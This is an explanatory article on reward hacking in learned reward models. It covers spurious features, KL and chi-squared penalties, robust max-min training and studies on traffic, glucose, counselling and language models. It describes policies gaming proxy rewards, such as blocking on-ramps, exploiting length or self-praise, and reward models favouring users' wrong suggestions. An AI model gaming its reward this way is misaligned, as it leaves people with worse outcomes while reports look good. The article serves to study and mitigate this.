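# Spurious Correlations and Reward Hacking in Learned Reward Models Beyond Language

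## What does it mean for a learned reward to rest on a spurious correlation?

A learned reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements, demonstrations or measured outcomes to score behaviour or outputs. Engineers use one when they can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. For example, people can tell whether a robot has folded a shirt or whether a picture fits its caption, and a laboratory test can show whether a molecule binds to a protein. A model trained on enough of these judgements and measurements can score new cases with little effort. A second system, called the policy in reinforcement learning, then learns to choose actions or produce outputs that score highly. The policy can be a robot controller, an image generator or a search over molecules.

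The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. It can diverge from that outcome because training data contain spurious features, which correlate with good outcomes in the data but do not cause them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the score while the true outcome stalls or gets worse. Researchers have studied it most closely in language models. How far it extends to image classifiers, simulated control, robots, image generators, molecular design and recommender systems is a separate question. Another question is whether removing an exploited feature solves the problem or the optimisation moves to another feature that also correlates with success.

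### Training a reward model

Many reward models learn from comparisons. A person looks at two outputs for the same input $x$ and picks one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. Training has to turn a pile of such choices into a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

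The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks $y^+$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the recorded choices, which pushes the score of each chosen output up relative to that of the rejected one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a model of this kind, built from the annotations of clinical psychologists, to score replies in counselling conversations. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score for a given input changes no probability, so many scoring rules fit the same choices equally well.

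When an attempt clearly succeeds or fails, a person or a program can label it 1 or 0, and researchers can train the model to predict that label. The model's output then approximates the probability of success. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on about 563,000 attempts at mathematics problems that an automatic checker had marked right or wrong.

A reward model can learn from measured properties by ordinary regression. If chemists have measured how strongly some molecules bind to a protein, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and measured strengths. A reward model can also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well. Training then gives demonstrated behaviour higher scores than other behaviour. Whatever the source, the data constrain the score only near the examples they contain.

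### Optimising a policy against the score

Selection, or best-of-$n$ sampling, is the simplest method. The policy produces $n$ candidates, and the engineer keeps the one with the highest score without changing the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In one common version the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, and each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average:

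$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Training repeats this for hundreds of steps, each time on new outputs from the current policy.

Engineers often add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, the policy before optimisation. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

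where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy produces two outputs equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimised policy produces the higher-scoring output 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times as often when $\beta = 0.2$. A smaller $\beta$, more candidates and more training steps all increase optimisation pressure. The formula depends only on the score, not on which features produced it, so a point for a spurious feature shifts the policy as much as a point for quality.

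### Why a feature that only accompanies success earns reward

*New paper* (2018), a note by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how proxies fail, gives an everyday example. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but practising basketball does not make anyone taller.

Suppose a statistician wants to predict adults' heights from records that include a rating of each person's basketball skill. Taller people play better on average, so a model that uses the rating predicts better than one that ignores it. The model's error is just as low on held-out data from another thousand adults in the same town. Then a sponsor starts paying people according to their predicted height. People practise basketball, which raises their skill and their predicted heights but not their actual heights.

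The check was accurate for the people it covered. None of the further thousand had taken up basketball to look tall on paper, so skill was still correlated with height among them. The payments then changed who had the skill and why. A larger check would have missed this too, because nobody had yet taken up basketball for the payments.

Training with the Bradley-Terry formula likewise gives weight to a feature that accompanies quality, whether or not the feature causes it. Suppose the score is $r = w_q q + w_s s$, where $q$ is an imperfect measure of quality and $s$ is a spurious feature. Let $\Delta s$ be the amount by which the chosen output exceeds the rejected one in $s$, and let $P$ be the probability that the model currently assigns to the recorded choice. Each step of gradient descent changes $w_s$ in proportion to the average of $(1-P)\,\Delta s$ over the data. If both weights start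 at zero, $P$ is initially one half for every pair, so $w_s$ starts to grow if the chosen outputs contain more of $s$ on average than the rejected ones. It returns to zero only if $s$ does not help explain the choices once $q$ is taken into account, and because $q$ is imperfect, $s$ usually does help.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives a causal account of this, in which a Bradley-Terry model cannot separate the content's effect on a score from the effect of the accompanying features. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on for its predictions. It can be harmless or even useful while the model is used only to predict. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, optimisation turns the correlation into a target. It also moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the comparison data, where the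 score is an extrapolation.

A reward model's test accuracy only partly predicts the result of optimising against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, optimised a language model against each, and treated each reward model in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between test accuracy and the result of optimisation was 0.75 under best-of-$n$ and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Drawing the test outputs from the model about to be optimised did not consistently help, which makes sense, since those outputs also date from before the optimisation.

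### Exploitation, succession and relocation

Claims about exploited features come in three grades of strength, and each grade needs its own kind of observation.

*Exploitation* means that a policy raised its score through a spurious feature. To establish it, an experimenter has to track the score, the feature and a measure of the true outcome that played no part in training. If the policy is exploiting the feature, the score and the feature rise while the independent measure stalls or falls. For the sponsored adults, the independent measure is the tape; elsewhere it may be the state of a simulator, a human rating or a laboratory assay. A reward model can overvalue a feature without being exploited, since the policy may never find that feature.

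Independence between training and evaluation matters because, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the two will tend to fail together if both rely on human approval. Even a second learned reward model can expose a fault, though it may have faults of its own. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to policies that refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt, but a held-out reward model marked the same refusals down.

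Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one known feature, such as particular words or self-praise, to the score from a language-model judge. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, which made exploitation easy to see. The policy learned to produce the feature in six of eight settings, and did so earlier where the feature was correlated with success at the start of training. On one dataset, exploitation began around step 116 for a feature slightly more common among successful outputs, and around step 478 for a feature whose odds among successes were about half its odds among failures. This pattern rests on only six cases, but the order was the same on both datasets.

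*Succession* means that people found different exploits one after another, which a dated record is enough to show. Suppose the sponsor notices the basketball, removes skill from the formula, and a month later finds people buying oversized shoes because the formula also counted shoe size. This sequence doesn't show that the change to the formula led people to buy the shoes. They may have been buying them all along without anyone noticing, or they may have been about to start anyway.

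*Relocation* is the causal claim that removing one exploited feature made a policy produce more of another, or made a model rely more heavily on another. Only a controlled comparison can support this claim. The sponsor would need to pay one group by the full formula and a similar group by the formula without basketball, then count the oversized shoes in both. In machine learning, this means comparing runs that use the same data, reference policy and amount of optimisation, and differ only in whether the feature was removed. Repeating the runs with several random seeds helps to rule out chance. A classifier has no policy, so the comparison measures how strongly the trained model depends on the remaining shortcut.

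Relocation is measured separately from harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write $\Delta_j$ for the difference between the two optimised policies in the average amount of some other spurious feature $j$, and $\Delta J$ for their difference in true outcome. $\Delta_j$ can be nonzero while $\Delta J$ is positive if the old exploit did more damage than its replacement. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed dataset can distinguish clean removal from relocation, even if the true reward of every item is known. The same reward model, corrected in the same way, can lead to either result depending on the reference policy. Any measurement that distinguishes the two has to include the outputs of the optimised policies.

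### The pattern in language models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for language, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five were sensitive to answer length, expressions of uncertainty, the order of answers and agreement with the user. Even on questions that a model could otherwise judge correctly, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. An older model overvalued long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against that bias, tended to score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

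Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in policies. Their predictor of mathematical success, which they froze and used as the reward, gave longer solutions lower scores even when correctness was equal. They subtracted a correction for length and trained four policies, each with a stronger correction than the last. Response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, respectively. Under the strongest correction, accuracy on a competition test rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, then fell to 16.2%. Replacing the graded score with a pass-or-fail reward kept length within 13% of its starting value. The sweep shows policies exploiting length in both directions, so it is weak evidence that exploitation shifts to a different feature.

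Baldo and colleagues address that question more directly. When they trained a counselling policy on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a second run, a separate language model inspected the policy's outputs every five steps and wrote penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. By step 187 it had written twenty penalties, for behaviours such as asking several questions at once and giving unrequested explanations, and the policy's final benchmark score was 3.80.

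The order in which the penalties were added need not mean that each one pushed the policy into a new habit, because the habits also spread in the run without penalties. By the end of that run, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the twenty habits, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two in the penalised run. The order of discovery also depended partly on the procedure, because each inspection could add at most one penalty.

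Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons targeting these habits. Test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy hacked the retrained model through mostly different habits. This result is more suggestive, but the newly found habits may have been just as common under the old reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether penalizing one exploit leads a model to another. They trained a small language model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each. From the lowest penalty to the highest, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the change. However,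 the rise in confidence is small, and the model's agreement with users who pushed back did not change significantly. Some of the lost accuracy may also come directly from the pressure to be brief rather than from a new exploit.

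## When does optimising a correlated proxy make the true outcome worse?

Some of the language models in these experiments got worse as their scores rose, but an inaccurate proxy can still be safe to optimise. Suppose a score equals the true outcome plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Candidates that score ten points above average then have true outcomes that are, on average, five points better than normal, and those that score twenty points above average have true outcomes ten points better. Half of each gain in score is noise, but the true outcome still improves. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true outcome without limit if the error is independent of the true outcome, extreme values of both are rare enough, and the true outcome has no ceiling.

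Spurious features break the independence because a policy can learn to produce them. The score then becomes least accurate for the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### Hacking as a fall below the reference policy

People usually pick a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and finding a quantity that goes with success there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this habit into a definition. Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\tilde R(s,a)$ be the proxy. The proxy counts as a correlated proxy if

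$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

Here $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The average runs over $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy's occupancy measure, which records how often that policy meets each situation and takes each action in it. So $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, measured on the reference policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

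$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$$

Their traffic simulation shows both halves of the definition. A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because when everyone drives normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. A policy optimised for average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never finish their commutes.

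The correlation requirement excludes trivial cases, such as optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, which makes the outcome worse but involves no plausible proxy. It still allows realistic proxies, because the two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Skalse and colleagues had tried in 2022 to define a proxy that no policy could hack, and found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies.

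The threshold makes the definition narrow. It does not count a policy as reward hacking if its true reward doubles and then falls most of the way back, or if it succeeds more often but also starts to fail in a dangerous way.

The correlation may also hold for one policy's behaviour but not for another's. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. Most earlier work had looked only at the agent trained alongside the reward.

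### Which outcomes grow under a KL penalty

Laidlaw's definition compares two averages. To see what happens to particular kinds of success and failure, sort a policy's behaviour into outcomes. Let outcome $i$ have score $r_i$ and make up a share $p_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the reference policy's attempts. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best new shares $p_i$ are those at which moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another gains nothing. The marginal value of probability, $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/p_i^{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta$, must therefore be the same number for every outcome. Solving for $p_i$, and requiring the shares to add up to one, gives

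$$p_i = \frac{p_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

This exponential tilt multiplies each old share by $e^{r_i/\beta}$, then divides by the sum of these products. If attempts within one outcome get different scores, the multiplier is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those attempts.

Take a task with four outcomes. The reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, and success scores 0.8. Two kinds of failure look like success to the reward model: look-alike A makes up 10% of attempts and scores 0.7, and look-alike B makes up 5% and scores 0.6. The other 65% are plain failures, which score 0.1. The tilt gives these shares as the penalty weakens:

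| Outcome (score) | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (0.8) | 20.0% | 42.0% | 67.0% | 81.9% | 93.3% |
| Look-alike A (0.7) | 10.0% | 17.2% | 20.3% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| Look-alike B (0.6) | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Plain failure (0.1) | 65.0% | 33.7% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, success and both types of look-alike failure have become more common, while plain failure has become less common. The usual checks pass because the reward model ranks every outcome in the right order and the success rate has more than doubled. However, look-alike failures have risen from 15% to 24% of attempts.

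Differentiating the tilt explains this pattern. As $1/\beta$ increases, each share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{d(1/\beta)} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. An outcome grows whenever it beats the average, whether or not it beats success. The reference policy's average is only 0.325, because plain failures drag it down, and both look-alikes clear it easily. The average then climbs as training proceeds. B starts to shrink once the average passes 0.6, by which time B has reached about 7.2%, and A starts to shrink once the average passes 0.7, at about 20.4%. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, put the same rule in words and tested it on robots.

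In this example more optimisation eventually fixes the problem, because nothing outscores success. If look-alike A's score is raised from 0.7 to 0.9, success still climbs at first, to about 50% at $\beta = 0.2$, but then falls to 21% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 1% at $\beta = 0.02$ as A replaces it. Success drops below its starting level at a $\beta$ just under 0.05, which meets Laidlaw's definition of hacking.

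Optimisation can do damage in two separate ways. If a failure outscores the average, its share grows for a while, and a failure that outscores success keeps growing until it has displaced success. Correcting A's score would also change B's share, because the shares always add up to one.

### Why a low average error is little protection

A reward model that is accurate on average can still score some failures above successes, and optimisation selects for those exceptions. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the best true reward any policy could earn and the true reward of the trained policy.

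Optimising a learned reward can make the true outcome worse even when the learned and true rewards are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose half of the reference policy's attempts succeed and have a true reward of 1, and half fail and have a true reward of 0. One attempt in 10,000 is an unusual kind of failure. The learned reward equals the true reward on every attempt except the unusual failure, where it is 2. Its average error is 0.0002, and its correlation with the true reward is above 0.999. A policy that maximises the learned reward without any constraint will produce the unusual failure every time, so its regret is the maximum possible.

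A KL penalty delays this outcome but doesn't rule it out. At $\beta = 0.2$ the tilt gives 96% success and 3% oddities, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 18% success and 82% oddities. The reward model's test error is the same in both settings, because neither the model nor the test data changes.

For a fixed dataset that covers every combination of situation and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If each combination appears with a frequency of at least $m$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that no single error exceeds $\varepsilon/m$. A policy's average score is then off by at most $\varepsilon/m$, and the difference between two policies' scores is off by at most $2\varepsilon/m$, so regret is at most $2\varepsilon/m$. Better coverage raises $m$ and so lowers this bound.

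The guarantee is weak when $m$ is small. In the example, $m$ is 1/10,000, so keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.000005. With images, long texts or molecules, most possible inputs never appear in the data, so $m$ is zero and there is no guarantee. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that language reward models with similar test accuracy led to quite different policies.

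### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The tilt describes where training ends at each penalty strength. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied the path training takes and explained geometrically why the true reward often improves and then declines.

They start from the fact that a policy's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure. This measure is a point in a space with one coordinate for each combination of situation and action. The average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. The points that policies can attain form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The faces exist because probabilities cannot be negative and the environment restricts where each action leads.

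Suppose the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart. A policy that starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction improves on both until it reaches a face. The fastest way to raise the proxy is then to move along that face, which may increase or reduce the true reward. The path changes direction again at each further face.

Suppose a cleaning robot can adjust how clean it gets a room, $y$, up to a maximum of 1, and how many passes it makes over the carpet, $x$, up to 3. The proxy reward is $x + y$. The true reward is $y - 0.2x$, because passes wear out the carpet. The gradients of the two rewards are 56 degrees apart. Starting from $x = y = 0$, steepest ascent on the proxy raises $x$ and $y$ equally until both reach 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.8. The room can't get any cleaner after that, so only extra passes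 still raise the proxy, and each one lowers the true reward by 0.2. At three passes, the proxy is 4 and the true reward has fallen to 0.4.

That result is still better than the robot's starting point of zero, so the decline isn't hacking in Laidlaw's sense. It would be hacking if the robot could make six passes, because the true reward would then end at −0.2.

The same geometry explains two patterns in Karwowski's results. The true reward is less likely to decline when the angle between it and the proxy is smaller, because there are fewer faces on which raising the proxy can lower the true reward. Stronger optimisation makes a decline more likely because the path meets more faces and gains less proxy reward per step on each new one.

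Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, using thousands of small artificial environments. These were grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies, some much closer to the true reward than others. They then optimised each proxy at a range of strengths. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

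That figure doesn't measure how often learned reward models fail, because Karwowski's proxies were random blends, not models trained on data in which some feature happened to accompany success. The experiments do show that a decline can happen without an unusual environment or a policy that understands its reward. A decline is still far from inevitable, since the other 80.7% of experiments had none.

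An engineer who is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$ can also use the geometry to decide when to stop optimising. The rule is to track how much the proxy rises per unit of distance that the occupancy measure moves, and to stop when this rate falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible rate. Past that point, at least one true reward consistent with the bound on the angle would start to decrease. For the cleaning robot, the rate is 1.41 on the first stretch and 1 along the edge. The threshold is 1.18, so the rule stops the robot exactly at the peak of the true reward.

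In Karwowski's experiments, this rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The cleaning robot example shows why. If passes were what mattered and cleaning did the damage, the true reward would be $x - 0.2y$. This lies at the same angle from the proxy, so the rule would stop the robot at 0.8 when it could have reached 2.8. The method also needs a trustworthy upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than this limit, the policy can lose as much as it would have without the rule.

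### Penalising where a policy goes

Instead of stopping early, one can add a penalty that keeps the policy near behaviour on which the proxy is known to work. The usual KL penalty compares how the new policy and the reference policy choose actions in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for tasks with many steps, because small differences in action can add up to a large difference in the situations the policy reaches.

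In Laidlaw and colleagues' blood-glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a general lower bound on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, the distinction between the two kinds of penalty disappears because small differences can't accumulate over later steps.

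They also replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right], \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both grow when the new policy does things that the reference policy rarely did, but KL grows much more slowly because of its logarithm. If the new policy always produces an output that the reference policy produced once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 9,999.

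That leniency can defeat the KL penalty altogether. Kwa and colleagues proved that if extreme errors are common enough (technically, if the errors are heavy-tailed), a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero and its true outcome stays no better than before. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts. Raising that rate to 1% adds at least ten points to the average score, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy can gain the same ten points by producing errors above a million just once in 100,000 attempts, for a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence instead rises from 100,000 to 100 million.

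Kwa and colleagues also sampled the scores of two language reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. A reward with an upper limit can't have them. This failure may therefore be rare in practice, but the ordinary kind, in which a failed outcome scores higher than a successful one, can happen without heavy tails.

The chi-squared divergence comes with a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

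$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never did. The reasoning is short. Split the standardised proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at a given chi-squared distance can gain at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ from the remainder. Any proxy gain beyond that must have come from the true reward.

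With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward is certain to have improved if $\chi^2$ is below 2.78. At a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and a weaker correlation requires a larger multiple. The divergence cannot be computed directly in a large environment, so a second network learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and its output is used to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

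Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on traffic, blood glucose and a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
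| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the proxy in all three environments, and in traffic its loss was 25 times the reference policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy beat the reference policy in all three. In traffic and glucose, it recovered about 85% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. In the pandemic environment it recovered only 11%, because the penalty kept it close to the reference policy and much better behaviour lay far away.

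Most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy measures. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, nearly as good as the −47.6 from chi-squared, while a chi-squared penalty on actions alone reached only −74.8. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the situations visited gave the best result, −10.24. The figures are optimistic for every method, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which an engineer who needs a proxy doesn't have.

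The traffic, pandemic control and glucose tests all used hand-written proxies, as did a fourth test, a toy grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Only the fifth test used a learned reward. It optimised a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger one's scores as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The definition covers learned rewards too, since a model that predicts the true reward well on the reference policy's behaviour will correlate with it there. But the large failures in the first three tests involved formulas that omitted or misweighted something, so they don't show a model picking up a spurious feature from data.

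### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Laidlaw's method still trains on one particular proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy equals $\rho$, and train the policy to maximise its worst-case performance across them, which is a max-min problem.

The minimum has an exact formula. One can write any such reward, in standardised form, as $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times something uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst reward makes the uncorrelated part as negative as it can in the places that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy did. In the notation above, the true gain under that reward is

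$$\rho\,\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde\Delta^2}$$

The policy gains at least this much under any other reward with the same correlation, so the expression is also a lower bound on the true gain. It is tighter than Laidlaw's bound. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.5, it guarantees a true gain of 0.38, while Laidlaw's guarantees 0.33. But both bounds reach zero when $\chi^2$ equals $\tilde\Delta^2/(1-\rho^2)$, so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. Any advantage of the max-min method must therefore come from the policies it finds.

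Liu and colleagues compared the methods in the same environments. They also noticed that Laidlaw's second network had received too few updates to estimate the ratio well, so some policies still strayed into situations that the reference policy never met. They therefore added a version of the chi-squared method with longer training for that network. Their reference policies score differently from Laidlaw's, so the figures below are comparable only with one another. The worst-case rows give the gain over the reference policy under the least favourable reward, in standard deviations:

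| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 |
| True reward: chi-squared penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 |
| True reward: chi-squared, longer training | −799 | −11.06 | −48,300 |
| True reward: max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 |
| Worst case: chi-squared penalty | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 |
| Worst case: chi-squared, longer training | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 |
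| Worst case: max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 |

The max-min policies did far better in the worst case, which they were trained to optimise. Results on the true reward were more mixed. The original chi-squared method did best in the traffic task but finished below the reference policy in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw's own definition. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, training the second network for longer closed almost the whole gap to max-min, so a good part of the improvement there seems to come from measuring the divergence properly.

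The worst-case figures are also all negative, so even the max-min policies were not guaranteed to beat the reference policy, although they did in these environments. Some of the rewards in the worst case are functions that nobody would want, and guarding against them is wasteful.

Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such functions by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Under that assumption, the worst-case gain was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they recalculated the worst case with the features of the real objective, including some that the proxy had left out, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The method therefore depends on knowing in advance which features matter, but proxies often fail because a feature was overlooked.

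Choosing $\rho$ is difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in traffic, pandemic, glucose and the tomato grid. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the max-min policy ended with less true reward than the reference policy. Only 0.3 and 0.4 improved on the reference policy in traffic, and only values of 0.7 and above did in glucose. At the matching settings, the chi-squared method did worse than the reference policy in 21 of 36 combinations, sometimes by tiny margins. Those settings covered a narrow range of penalties, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

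Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of behaviour for which someone has measured the true reward, and using the low end of the confidence interval. This is feasible where human ratings or laboratory assays are available for a few hundred cases. It would not have helped in the earlier example, though, because a sample of a few hundred attempts would probably contain no one-in-10,000 oddity, and the estimated correlation would be 1.

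## What should happen, in theory, when one exploited feature is removed?

Chi-squared penalties and max-min training guard against exploits that nobody has identified. Once an engineer has found an exploit, a more direct remedy is to remove the feature behind it from the reward model. Other problems can then appear, for three reasons.

After one exploited feature is removed, an observer may see that problem shrink and another grow, for any of three reasons. The removed feature may have been correcting another shortcut's mistakes, which are now exposed (lost support). A reward model refitted without the feature may put more weight on a correlated one (absorbed credit). Or the policy may produce other exploits more often, although the reward model values them exactly as before (redistributed behaviour). Lost support isn't relocation, because the model doesn't rely more on another feature and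 the policy doesn't produce that feature more often.

### Lost support

Suppose a reward model judges from photographs whether a robot has folded a shirt. It uses the shape of the cloth, which is the true feature, and two shortcuts, a tidy table and bright light, which accompanied good folds in the training photographs. Each feature votes for success or failure. If a feature's vote is right in a share $q$ of the training examples, its strength is

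$$s = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A shape reading is correct 88% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2. The table is correct 82% of the time (strength 1.5), and the light is correct 92% of the time (strength 2.5).

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved that a simple linear model combines such votes by addition. Define the margin of a case as

$$M = s_{\mathrm{true}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagreeing}} s_j$$

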